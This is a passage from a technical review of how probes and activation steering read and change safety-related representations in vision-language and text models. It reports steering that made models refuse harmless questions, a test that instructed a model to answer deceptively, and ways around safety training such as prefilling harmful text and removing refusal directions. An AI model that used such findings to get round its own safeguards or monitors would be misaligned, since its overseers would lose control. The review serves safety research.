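The safe and unsafe halves of the data differ in topic. The harmful phrases written on the unsafe pictures come from scenarios such as hate speech, fraud and malware, while the safe questions, generated by GPT-4, cover nine other categories, including daily activities, health and finance. Both halves were made into image–question pairs with the same procedure.

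Both halves therefore have a similar format, and the presence of text in the image doesn't reveal the label. But they differ in topic, in the phrases written on the images and in who wrote the questions. A vision encoder that can recognise some of the written words could sort many images by vocabulary, much as naive Bayes sorts text prompts. This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since the harm is in the phrase, but results on this dataset can't show whether a classifier uses the phrase's meaning or only recognises a few typical words or topics.

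The VLGuard figure needs a different explanation. Each safe image in that dataset comes with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so a classifier that sees only the image gets exactly one of the two right. The vision encoder scored 50.00% whether the researchers used one, 16 or 32 of its best sources of activations. This suggests that they tested only such pairs. If so, the score results from the dataset's design and doesn't show how well the encoder recognises harmful images.

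This makes the detector's 88.6% accuracy after transfer from MM-SafetyBench to VLGuard more informative. If the VLGuard test consisted of these pairs, a detector that used only the images would have scored 50%, so this one must also have used the instructions. However, the instructions alone could be enough to classify the VLGuard examples. A classifier that receives only the instructions would show how much the activations add.

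Researchers sometimes try to remove such cues from the activations. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the text model Qwen3-14B that identified three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then subtracted from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

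But each type of reasoning came from a single source, so adjusting for source also removed the label information. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning perfectly. The same adjustment would be uninformative for the MM-SafetyBench comparison, where source and label also coincide. Only new examples in which the source doesn't determine the label can settle the question.

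### Controls for a probe on safe and unsafe responses

The Multi-Response experiment rules out the prompt and image as cues, but the probe may still be using refusal wording to classify responses as safe. A stronger test would add responses in which harmfulness varies independently of refusal, polite openings and topic.

The table shows how three probes that each rely on a single cue would classify five kinds of response. The opening probe marks a response as safe if it begins with an apology or a similar courtesy, the refusal probe if it declines the request, and the topic probe if the request is harmless.

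| Response | True label | Opening probe | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic refusal of a harmful request | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Direct answer to a harmless question | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harmless advice in reply to a harmful request | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful answer without a polite opening | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
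| Harmful answer with a polite opening | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | | 40% | 60% | 60% |

On a dataset with only the first and fourth kinds, the opening and refusal probes would both score 100%. Average accuracy can still mislead on the larger set, where a probe that combined refusal and topic would score 80%, failing only on harmless advice in reply to a harmful request. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of response.

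The test set would need the following:

- **Unsafe answers that open politely.** Researchers can put the same courteous sentence before harmful answers and harmless ones. A probe for harm should give each answer nearly the same score as before.
- **Safe answers that don't refuse.** These should include ordinary answers to harmless questions as well as harmless replies to harmful requests, such as an explanation of the legal risks. Otherwise the probe can treat every substantive answer to a harmful request as unsafe.
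- **Matched length and topic.** Each unsafe answer needs a safe counterpart of similar length on the same subject. Cutting long answers off mid-sentence would introduce a new cue. A classifier that uses only length and word counts can check whether the matching worked.
- **Whole datasets held out.** The test responses should come from different collections and different authors or models than the training responses. Results for each dataset matter more than the average, because in Fomin's study the drop in accuracy on new data ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on the dataset.

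## Does the model use what the probe reads?

The model sometimes uses what the probe reads. In three VLMs asked to judge safety, changing activations along a readable safety direction changed the verdict, but only in later layers. In other experiments, layers where probes are very accurate were poor places to change behaviour. Probe accuracy shows that an activation contains a distinction, but researchers have to change the activation and check the output to find out whether the rest of the network depends on that distinction.

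### How a probe can read what later layers ignore

Suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (0, 0) for safe requests and (3, 1) for unsafe ones. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second only 0.5. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe weights each number by its gap divided by its variance:

$$w = \left(\frac{3}{3^2},\ \frac{1}{0.5^2}\right) \approx (0.33,\ 4)$$

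The probe is about 87% accurate and relies mostly on the second number. Suppose the later layers don't use that number and produce a refusal whenever the first number is above 1.5. The table starts from a typical unsafe request and changes one or both numbers to their safe averages. The probe's boundary is halfway between the classes, and positive scores mean unsafe.

| Activation | Probe score | Model refuses |
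|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | Yes |
| (3, 0) | −1.5 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | No |
| (0, 0) | −2.5 | No |

Changing the first number stops the model from refusing, but the probe still classifies the request as unsafe. Changing the second reverses the probe's classification without affecting the model's behaviour.

In real networks, changing an activation that the probe reads may also have no effect on the output because a later layer overwrites the information or other token positions hold copies of it. Removing attention heads is one way to test whether their activations affect the output. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, is more precise because it changes the activation to a value that the model itself produced.

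### Pairs with opposite verdicts

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used patching to study safety verdicts in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their dataset, SSU-Bench, consists of pairs in which a small change makes a safe combination of image and prompt unsafe.

In 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and the prompts differ in one word or number. For example, a picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the prompt asks whether the user can stand "behind" or "beyond" it. In 60 image pairs, the prompt stays the same and part of the image changes. For example, the prompt asks "Can I cross the light now?" and the traffic signal differs between the two images. Two annotators reviewed every example and kept it only if they agreed that each image and prompt was harmless alone and that the two combinations had the intended labels.

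The researchers told the models to answer "Yes" if a combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. They then computed the probability of a safe verdict from the scores $z$ that the model gave these two words:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

To patch the railing example, they first ran the model on the "behind" prompt and stored its activations. They then ran it on the "beyond" prompt, replaced the activation at one position in one layer with the stored one, and let the remaining layers continue. Recovery measures how far the verdict moves:

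$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe run}}}{P_{\text{safe run}} - P_{\text{unsafe run}}}$$

If the probability of a safe verdict is 0.1 in the unsafe run, 0.9 in the safe run and 0.5 after patching, recovery is 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it raised the probability to its value in the safe run.

The patching experiments included only pairs in which the model classified both examples correctly. Text pairs also had to differ in exactly one token after preprocessing. This left 36 text pairs and 25 image pairs for Qwen, 32 and 15 for InternVL3, and 26 and 25 for Gemma.

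### Influence passes to the final token

In the text pairs, patching the changed word gave a recovery near 1 in the early layers. The effect then fell to about zero partway through the network. Around the same layers, patching the final input token went from having little effect to giving nearly full recovery. Patching the positions in between had much smaller effects on average.

Both ends of this pattern follow from the model's design. In the first layers, the changed word is almost the only difference between the runs, so replacing it nearly turns one input into the other. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final token alone, so patching that token must give full recovery. The informative results are where the transition happens and how abrupt it is.

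Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the handoff layer as the first layer where patching the final token from the safe run into the unsafe run gives an average recovery above 0.5. The table shows this layer and the average recovery just before and at the handoff.

| Model | Layers | Handoff, text pairs | Recovery, text pairs | Handoff, image pairs | Recovery, image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
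| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 0.426 → 0.694 | 44 | 0.086 → 0.513 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 0.350 → 0.617 | 18 | 0.068 → 0.526 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 0.496 → 0.813 | 26 | 0.394 → 0.903 |

The handoff therefore occurs at a relative depth of 0.54 to 0.70. Patching from the unsafe run into the safe one instead moved the handoff by at most two layers.

For image pairs, the researchers patched all visual tokens that overlapped the edited region. Recovery in early layers was substantial but generally below 1, partly because 46 of the 60 pairs also had small differences outside the region and the vision encoder can spread information beyond it. The effect of patching the region faded before patching the final token began to have a strong effect. In the layers between, patching either site alone did not control the verdict, so the information was probably spread over several other positions.

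Patching replaces the whole activation, so it carries over every difference between the two runs. To isolate what the pairs have in common, the researchers also added the average safe-minus-unsafe difference across the other pairs to the activation at the final token. This became effective at about the same layers as patching, though it sometimes overshot, especially in InternVL3. Their linear readout measures activations along the same kind of direction, so the late verdict in these models depends on something a simple probe can read.

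### The readout follows the verdict, mistakes included

The readout predicts a model's verdict poorly in the early layers, but in later layers it matches the verdict better than it matches the human labels. The table compares the two for all 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs, including those the models got wrong.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image pairs** | | | |
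| AUC for the verdict at handoff | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy for the verdict at handoff | 89.2% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| AUC of a typical random direction | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| AUC for the human label, last layer | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| **Text pairs** | | | |
| AUC for the verdict at handoff | 0.997 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy for the verdict at handoff | 95.6% | 93.0% | 100% |
| AUC of a typical random direction | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
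| AUC for the human label, last layer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The researchers computed the readout's direction from the human labels, but its scores predicted the model's verdicts better than they predicted those labels. Training a probe on correct labels therefore doesn't guarantee that it detects the truth. If the model's decision is the largest consistent difference between the two classes, the probe will mostly detect that decision.

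The models' errors limit how well such a readout can match the labels. A score of 1 for every safe verdict and 0 for every unsafe one would have an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, because the two classes are equally large. The models misclassified 12% to 24% of the text inputs, so this AUC would be 0.76 to 0.88. The readout's actual AUCs are somewhat higher, at 0.84 to 0.94, which is possible because its graded scores can rank a low-confidence wrong verdict below a high-confidence correct one.

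A safety monitor built on this readout would tend to repeat the model's mistakes, such as judging a dangerous combination to be safe. The experiment did not test other positions or directions, where the correct answer might still be readable.

For image pairs, a probe on the final token could first predict the verdict with an AUC above 0.9 four layers before the handoff in Qwen, six layers before it in Gemma, and at the handoff in InternVL3. In the layers between these two points in Qwen and Gemma, replacing the final token's activation moves the answer less than halfway, even though the probe can predict the verdict from it. One likely reason is that attention in later layers still brings in information from the other, unpatched positions. The exact gap depends on the two thresholds, and the probing and patching used different sets of pairs.

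These results are still answers to a classification question, not refusals in ordinary use. Because "Yes" meant safe in every run, the late direction could represent the upcoming word "Yes" or "No" instead of safety. Swapping the meanings of the two answers, or adding the same vector during an unrelated yes-or-no question, would distinguish the two. The samples are also small, with only 15 image pairs for InternVL3, and the patching results include no pairs that the models misjudged.

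### Steering LLaVA at different layers

In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary responses. They added a vector to the activations of one layer while the model wrote its answer:

$$x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l) + \alpha\, r_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe responses, with the sign that makes answers safer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In a second version, they instead added vectors to 70% of the attention heads in one layer, using a separate vector for each head.

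To compare settings, they combined safety and usefulness in a composite score:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean reduction in ASR} + 3 \times \text{mean change in accuracy}$$

The ASR is averaged over four safety benchmarks, and accuracy over two sets of ordinary questions, ScienceQA and GQA. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best setting lowered the ASR by 47.52 points on SafeBench, 34.93 and 45.24 on two parts of VLGuard, and 53.44 on MM-SafetyBench. Accuracy fell by 7.10 points on ScienceQA and 0.19 on GQA:

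$$\frac{47.52 + 34.93 + 45.24 + 53.44}{4} + 3 \times \frac{-7.10 - 0.19}{2} = 45.28 - 10.94 \approx 34.35$$

They tried four steering strengths at each of seven layers. The table shows each layer's best score, with the strength that produced it in brackets, and the score for whole-layer steering at the highest strength.

| Layer | Whole layer, best score | Whole layer, strength 2.0 | Heads, best score |
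|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.4 (2.0) | 12.4 | 9.5 (2.0) |
| 9 | 25.6 (1.5) | 20.4 | 27.5 (2.0) |
| 14 | 20.2 (1.5) | 11.5 | 29.4 (2.0) |
| 19 | 19.0 (1.5) | 15.7 | 34.3 (2.0) |
| 24 | 15.1 (1.0) | −12.5 | 19.0 (2.0) |
| 29 | 6.4 (1.0) | −21.3 | 12.7 (2.0) |
| 31 | 1.6 (1.0) | −28.2 | 3.1 (2.0) |

Probe accuracy did not predict where steering works across layers 9 to 31. The response probes had an average accuracy above 90% at every layer from the sixth on, but the best steering score for heads was 34.3 at layer 19 and 3.1 at layer 31.

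A vector can affect behaviour even when its composite score is low. Steering whole layers at layer 24 and beyond sharply lowered the ASR on SafeBench, but it also damaged accuracy. At layer 31 with a strength of 2.0, the model often refused even harmless questions. The late vector promotes refusal for every kind of request. With so few layers left, the network may have little chance to combine the vector with the content of the request, and the vector may mostly make the next words more likely to be an apology.

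The exact best layer is uncertain. At a strength of 1.0, steering all of layer 14 scored 19.5 and layer 9 scored 15.0, so the ranking depends on the strength. The vectors may also differ in length between layers, so the same $\alpha$ could steer some layers more strongly than others. The best scores in the grid are also the paper's main results, so the researchers evaluated the method on the benchmarks they had used to choose its settings. This makes the top scores somewhat optimistic, but it can't explain a 31-point difference between layers.

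The best setting for heads scored 8.7 points higher than the best for whole layers, partly because the score gives accuracy a weight of 3. About half of the gain came from safer answers and half from better accuracy on ScienceQA.

Li and colleagues also tried steering along the probe's own weights instead of the difference in means. For heads, this gave a much lower score in all three VLMs they tested:

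| Model | Difference in means | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.35 | 23.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 29.98 | 22.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.81 | 24.64 |

The two-number example suggests why. Its probe weights point almost entirely along the second number, because that number is less noisy. Moving a typical safe activation past the refusal threshold would require adding a vector about 18 units long in the direction of the probe weights, but only 1.6 in the direction of the difference in means. The weights give the direction that best separates the classes, which can differ from the direction in which activations move when a request becomes unsafe.

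The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of equal length. This control matters particularly because vectors from LLaVA-1.5-7B also gave good scores in MiniGPT-v2 and InternVL2-8B, reaching 28.1 in each. That result is surprising, since activations of the same length don't necessarily represent information in the same way in different models. Part of the effect might therefore not depend on the exact direction.

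### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) directly compared reading and steering in three models that process text, audio and images, using emotions instead of safety. At each layer, they trained probes to recognise emotions and measured how much an added emotion vector changed the emotion of the generated text. They scaled each vector to the length of the activation, which makes layers easier to compare.

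| Model | Layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, adding a joy vector at layer 27 raised the average probability of joy assigned by a separate classifier by only 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding the joy vector at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and adding it at four layers at once raised it by 0.55.

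The paper's headline 26-fold difference compares four layers with one. Comparing single layers gives a factor of about seven, and even this is unreliable because the effect at layer 27 can't be distinguished from zero. The correlations are positive in all three models, so layers that were easier to read tended to be somewhat better to steer. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues decided to count a model as mismatched if its correlation was below 0.30 or its peaks for reading and steering were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion.

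Which layer has the best probe means little if probes perform almost equally well across layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe quality in three language models varied little from three eighths of the way through the layers onward. In Qwen, the layer used in the study had an average AUC of 0.957 and the best layer 0.960, a difference so small that chance can determine which layer scores highest.

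Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best once a representation is stable but before the model's next word is settled. In Qwen, the effect of steering peaked at about layer 19, while the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates only at layer 23. Layer 27 is the last, so no later layer could act on a change made there.

They turned this idea into a formula that predicts the best steering layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining. The formula was exact for Qwen and one layer off for Phi-4, but they fitted two parameters separately for each model, which makes it easy to match a single layer. Even so, it missed by nine layers for MiniCPM. Steering several layers at once also had no clear effect on joy in that model, so its best steering layer is less certain.

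The best steering layers had relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74, a range the paper proposes as a general guide. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 19 falls within it, but layer 9, the best for whole-layer steering, does not. The two studies also measure success differently, since Li and colleagues penalise lost accuracy.

Later layers can also undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers steered a language model along probe weights at one layer, chosen because probes did well there. The activations shifted at that layer, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the shift lasted until the output.

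However, probe accuracy is sometimes a useful guide to which layers to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports rank correlations between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. The correlation was 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT, where the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other, but 0.004 for speaker gender in Whisper.

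### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

Even if a direction influences the model, much of the information a probe reads along it may have no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in the text model Gemma-2-9B with an AUC of 0.98. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and then removed the probe's direction from the activations at layer 20. This changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, so the direction affects behaviour, but most answers did not depend on it.

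To find out which parts of the direction matter, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each one lines up with the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The top 200 features on the two lists had only 22 in common. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features:

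| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features best aligned with the probe shifted its score about three times as much as those high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. The two-number example shows the same kind of mismatch. The probe still helped find influential features once Tiwari and colleagues accounted for how active each feature was. Their results cover one model and mainly one layer. Removing the features high on both lists did not make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

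Similar mismatches occur in models that process images. Karamat and colleagues found that deeper layers of Qwen3-VL-4B's vision encoder clearly separate safe from unsafe inputs along a direction that has little influence on refusals. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing a single direction from the generation pathway selectively impaired spatial reasoning, but none of the removals tested in the understanding pathway did, even though probes could read spatial information there.

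An image's influence can also be hard to see in the answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* examined cases where a cautious VLM declined to answer a harmless question. Corrupting the image changed the score of the first word in the response, so the image was influencing the model even though the response didn't describe it. But that first word was usually part of the refusal, so this measurement alone can't show that the model retained the correct answer.

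*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison in VLM safety between the units that probes can read and the units that influence refusals. A unit here is a single number in an activation. In each of ten VLMs, the researchers screened about a million units with probes trained to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered. The screening flagged 1,800 to 2,300 units per model. Causal tests, repeated over three rounds of screening, confirmed that 48 to 130 units per model influence refusals of harmful text and that zero to nine influence refusals of harmful images.

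The causal tests may have missed some influential units, because they had a fixed budget and examined units one at a time. They could miss a signal spread thinly over many units. The low count for images therefore doesn't show that harmful pictures have no effect on the models.

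## Is safety a shallow or a deep concept in these models?

Safety is shallow in some senses but not in others. Probes can often detect obvious harm in early layers, and safety training in several text models mainly changed the first few words of an answer. But probes detect harm that depends on an image and a text together only in much later layers, and steering towards safer answers has worked best in the middle layers.

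### Four meanings of "shallow"

Li and colleagues suggested that safety might be a shallow concept, by which they meant that a plot of layer 9 clearly separated their examples. "Shallow" can also refer to other properties, each with its own test.

| Meaning of "shallow" | Test |
|---|---|
| Readable in early layers | Train a probe on every layer |
| Simple in form | Check whether one direction separates the classes or controls the behaviour |
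| Limited to the first words of the answer | Compare models with and without safety training at each token of the answer |
| Acting early in the network | Change activations at each layer and measure the effect on the answer |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. It uses all its layers to produce every word, so a change limited to the first word of an answer can still depend on the last layer. Similarly, a single direction may control behaviour only in late layers, as in the experiments on safety verdicts.

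Harmful prompts can be detected from a model's activations even when the model has no tendency to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a direction fitted to 100 examples per class linearly separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 text models. The 12 included base models, which lack safety training, and versions modified to stop refusing.

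To find where a refusal begins in a VLM, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave three models harmful text and told them to apologise and decline if the input was toxic. They converted the last token's activation at each layer $j$ into word probabilities $P_j$ and computed the change from the previous layer:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

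Refusal was defined as beginning at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word in the vocabulary. The last token's attention to the harmful words peaked at about the same layers. Blocking this attention in five layers at a time reduced refusals most when the block covered those layers. A probe might detect the harmful words much earlier, but the refusal depended on attention moving that information to the last token.

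The same layers rarely produced a refusal when the harm was in an image. Xu and colleagues compared harmful images with captions of the same images. Across seven kinds of content, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B avoided a toxic answer for an average of 33% of the captions but only 0.9% of the images. Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 75% and 4.6%. Adding the caption's average activation to the visual tokens made the models safer, especially when it was added at the layers where refusals of text began.

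### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use "shallow" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and compared a safety-trained model with its base model at each position $k$ of the answer:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

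Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose only "I" and "Sure" are possible. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is 1.34. If the two possible tokens at a later position have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 in one model and 0.50 each in the other, the divergence is 0.005. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

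The first tokens largely determined whether the rest of the answer was safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions. Starting the base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. Starting the aligned models' answers with harmful text raised their share of harmful answers from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

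*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that most of the learning in safety training happens at the tokens that start a refusal. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun, so the later tokens provide little training signal.

Other training methods produce different patterns. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence on safety data stayed high throughout the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and the difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment. Shallowness in this sense therefore comes from the training method rather than from the concept of safety itself.

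These results show how easily a probe could recognise Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals from their opening words. They don't show how many layers a model needs to recognise harm, because they concern positions in the answer.

### How researchers have measured concept depth

Li and colleagues' plots show only safety, but *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares nine tasks across nine text models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on each layer with 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

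Two numbers summarise each curve. If $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy at layer $i$ of $d$ layers, the variation rate is $\beta_i = \alpha_i / \alpha_{i-1}$. The jumping point is the first relative depth where accuracy rises by at least a tenth:

$$J = \min\left\{\frac{i}{d} : \beta_i \ge 1.1\right\}$$

The converging point is meant to show where accuracy levels off:

$$C = \max\left\{\frac{i}{d} : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\right\}$$

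Suppose a model has eight layers, numbered from 0, with accuracies of 52%, 53%, 60%, 75%, 84%, 86%, 86% and 85%. The jumping point is layer 2, or 2/8 = 0.25. Accuracy levels off at layer 5, but the formula puts the converging point at layer 7, because "max" selects the last layer where accuracy hardly changes. Using "min" instead would give layer 1, before the rise. The researchers probably intended the first layer after the jump where accuracy levels off, since they report early converging points for some tasks.

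The jumping point also wouldn't work for many safety probes, because accuracy that starts above 91% can't rise by a tenth. The text probes that were 94% to 98% accurate at the first layer, for example, would have no jumping point.

The next table groups the tasks as Jin and colleagues did and adds the average accuracy of three models when asked the questions directly.

| Task | Accuracy when asked directly | Where the probes succeed |
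|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | 64.9% | Shallow layers |
| HateEval (hate speech) | 76.4% | Shallow layers |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 66.0% | Intermediate layers |
| STSA (film reviews) | 91.2% | Intermediate layers |
| Cities (locations of cities) | 92.0% | Intermediate layers |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | Intermediate layers |
| Coinflip (tracking a coin) | 59.2% | Harder at every depth |
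| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.7% | Harder at every depth |
| Counterfact (factual statements) | 71.3% | Deeper layers, with lower accuracy |

The researchers conclude that models acquire simpler concepts in shallower layers, but the pattern is less clear than that. CommonClaim has the second-lowest direct accuracy but belongs to the shallowest group, while IMDb has the highest and belongs to the intermediate group. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a task easy if probes did well on it at early or middle depths.

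A concept may also appear shallow because later layers add little that a probe can use. Accuracy on HateEval, the task closest to safety, was roughly stable from the initial layers but reached only about 80%. Early layers may capture the vocabulary of hate speech, while cases that require more context remain hard to classify at every layer.

Concept depth depends on the model and input as well as the concept. Larger models tended to converge at earlier relative depths. In Gemma-2B, adding a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the text delayed convergence. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* measures an onset layer for each prompt, along with the slope and curvature of its harmfulness score across layers. A detector using these measurements had an average F1 score of 89.3% on eight benchmarks with the text model OLMo2-7B.

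Researchers could train the same probes on a VLM's language layers, but any visual concept may appear deep at the last token because image information arrives there late. They would therefore need to compare safety with a harmless visual concept as well as with text concepts. None of the VLM safety studies discussed so far compares the layer profile of safety with those of such control concepts.

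### The case for a shallow concept

The evidence that safety is a shallow concept is strongest for obvious harm. Li and colleagues' response probes did well from layer 6, and text probes did well even at the first layer. Llorente-Saguer's results also fit the idea that models learn a simple feature of harmful requests during ordinary pretraining.

Refusal can also have a simple form. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one vector to the activations of 13 open chat models made them refuse harmless instructions. Early layers may also matter for behaviour, since the attention heads whose removal most reduced refusals in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2 were mostly in earlier layers.

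Harmful requests usually name the harmful thing, so detecting the word "bomb" in a request for building instructions may be a large part of detecting the harm. The objection that early probes detect only words therefore doesn't settle the question, since a concept can be shallow because simple cues are enough to identify it in most cases.

### The case against

Simple cues fail when the same words can be safe or unsafe. The text probes that did well at the first layer missed most harmful prompts from an unfamiliar dataset. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, a forum report on how these directions develop during training, found that early in training AUC was already high but fell sharply when the researchers removed vocabulary shared by the training and test examples. The result concerns stages of training rather than layers, but it shows that high AUC can come from word cues before a model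 has learned a more general distinction.

When an image and a prompt are each harmless but dangerous together, no single word or object reveals the danger. In the three VLMs tested on such pairs, the model's verdict became readable at a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.64. The obvious cases may therefore be misleading about how early models can recognise harm in general.

Interventions also point to later layers. Steering LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 4 had little effect compared with steering at layers 9 to 19. In *Experiments on Refusal Shape in LLMs*, a small forum study of the 32-layer text model Llama-2-7b-chat, adding a refusal vector sharply increased refusals only after about layer 10. The results for early attention heads are consistent with this, because removing an early step can disrupt everything that depends on it, even if the decision to refuse happens later.

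*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports several refusal directions that work independently of each other. One direction can therefore be sufficient to cause refusals without being the only mechanism behind them, and its effectiveness does not prove that safety has only one dimension.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Safety may also combine two different concepts, harmfulness and refusal, which is another reason not to treat it as one shallow concept. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that text models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that follow the user's text. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template.

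They built two reference clusters, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it answered. They then tested the cases where harmfulness and behaviour disagree, measuring at each layer which cluster an activation $h_l$ was closer to:

$$s_l = \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here $\mu_l$ is the centre of a cluster, and a positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful instructions.

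| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by what the model did next. Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that the activations at the end of the prompt also represent harmfulness, but the model misjudged these instructions.

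To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 84°. Adding either vector made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Their conference slides give these examples:

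| User wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the vector may simply promote words of refusal, including "No", and so hide a change in the model's judgement. The bomb example is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have strengthened the answer "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". One of the researchers told a reader that the direction elicits refusal words in a shallow way, which may differ from a decision to decline.

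A harmfulness detector based on activations at the end of the instruction correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal changed little after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

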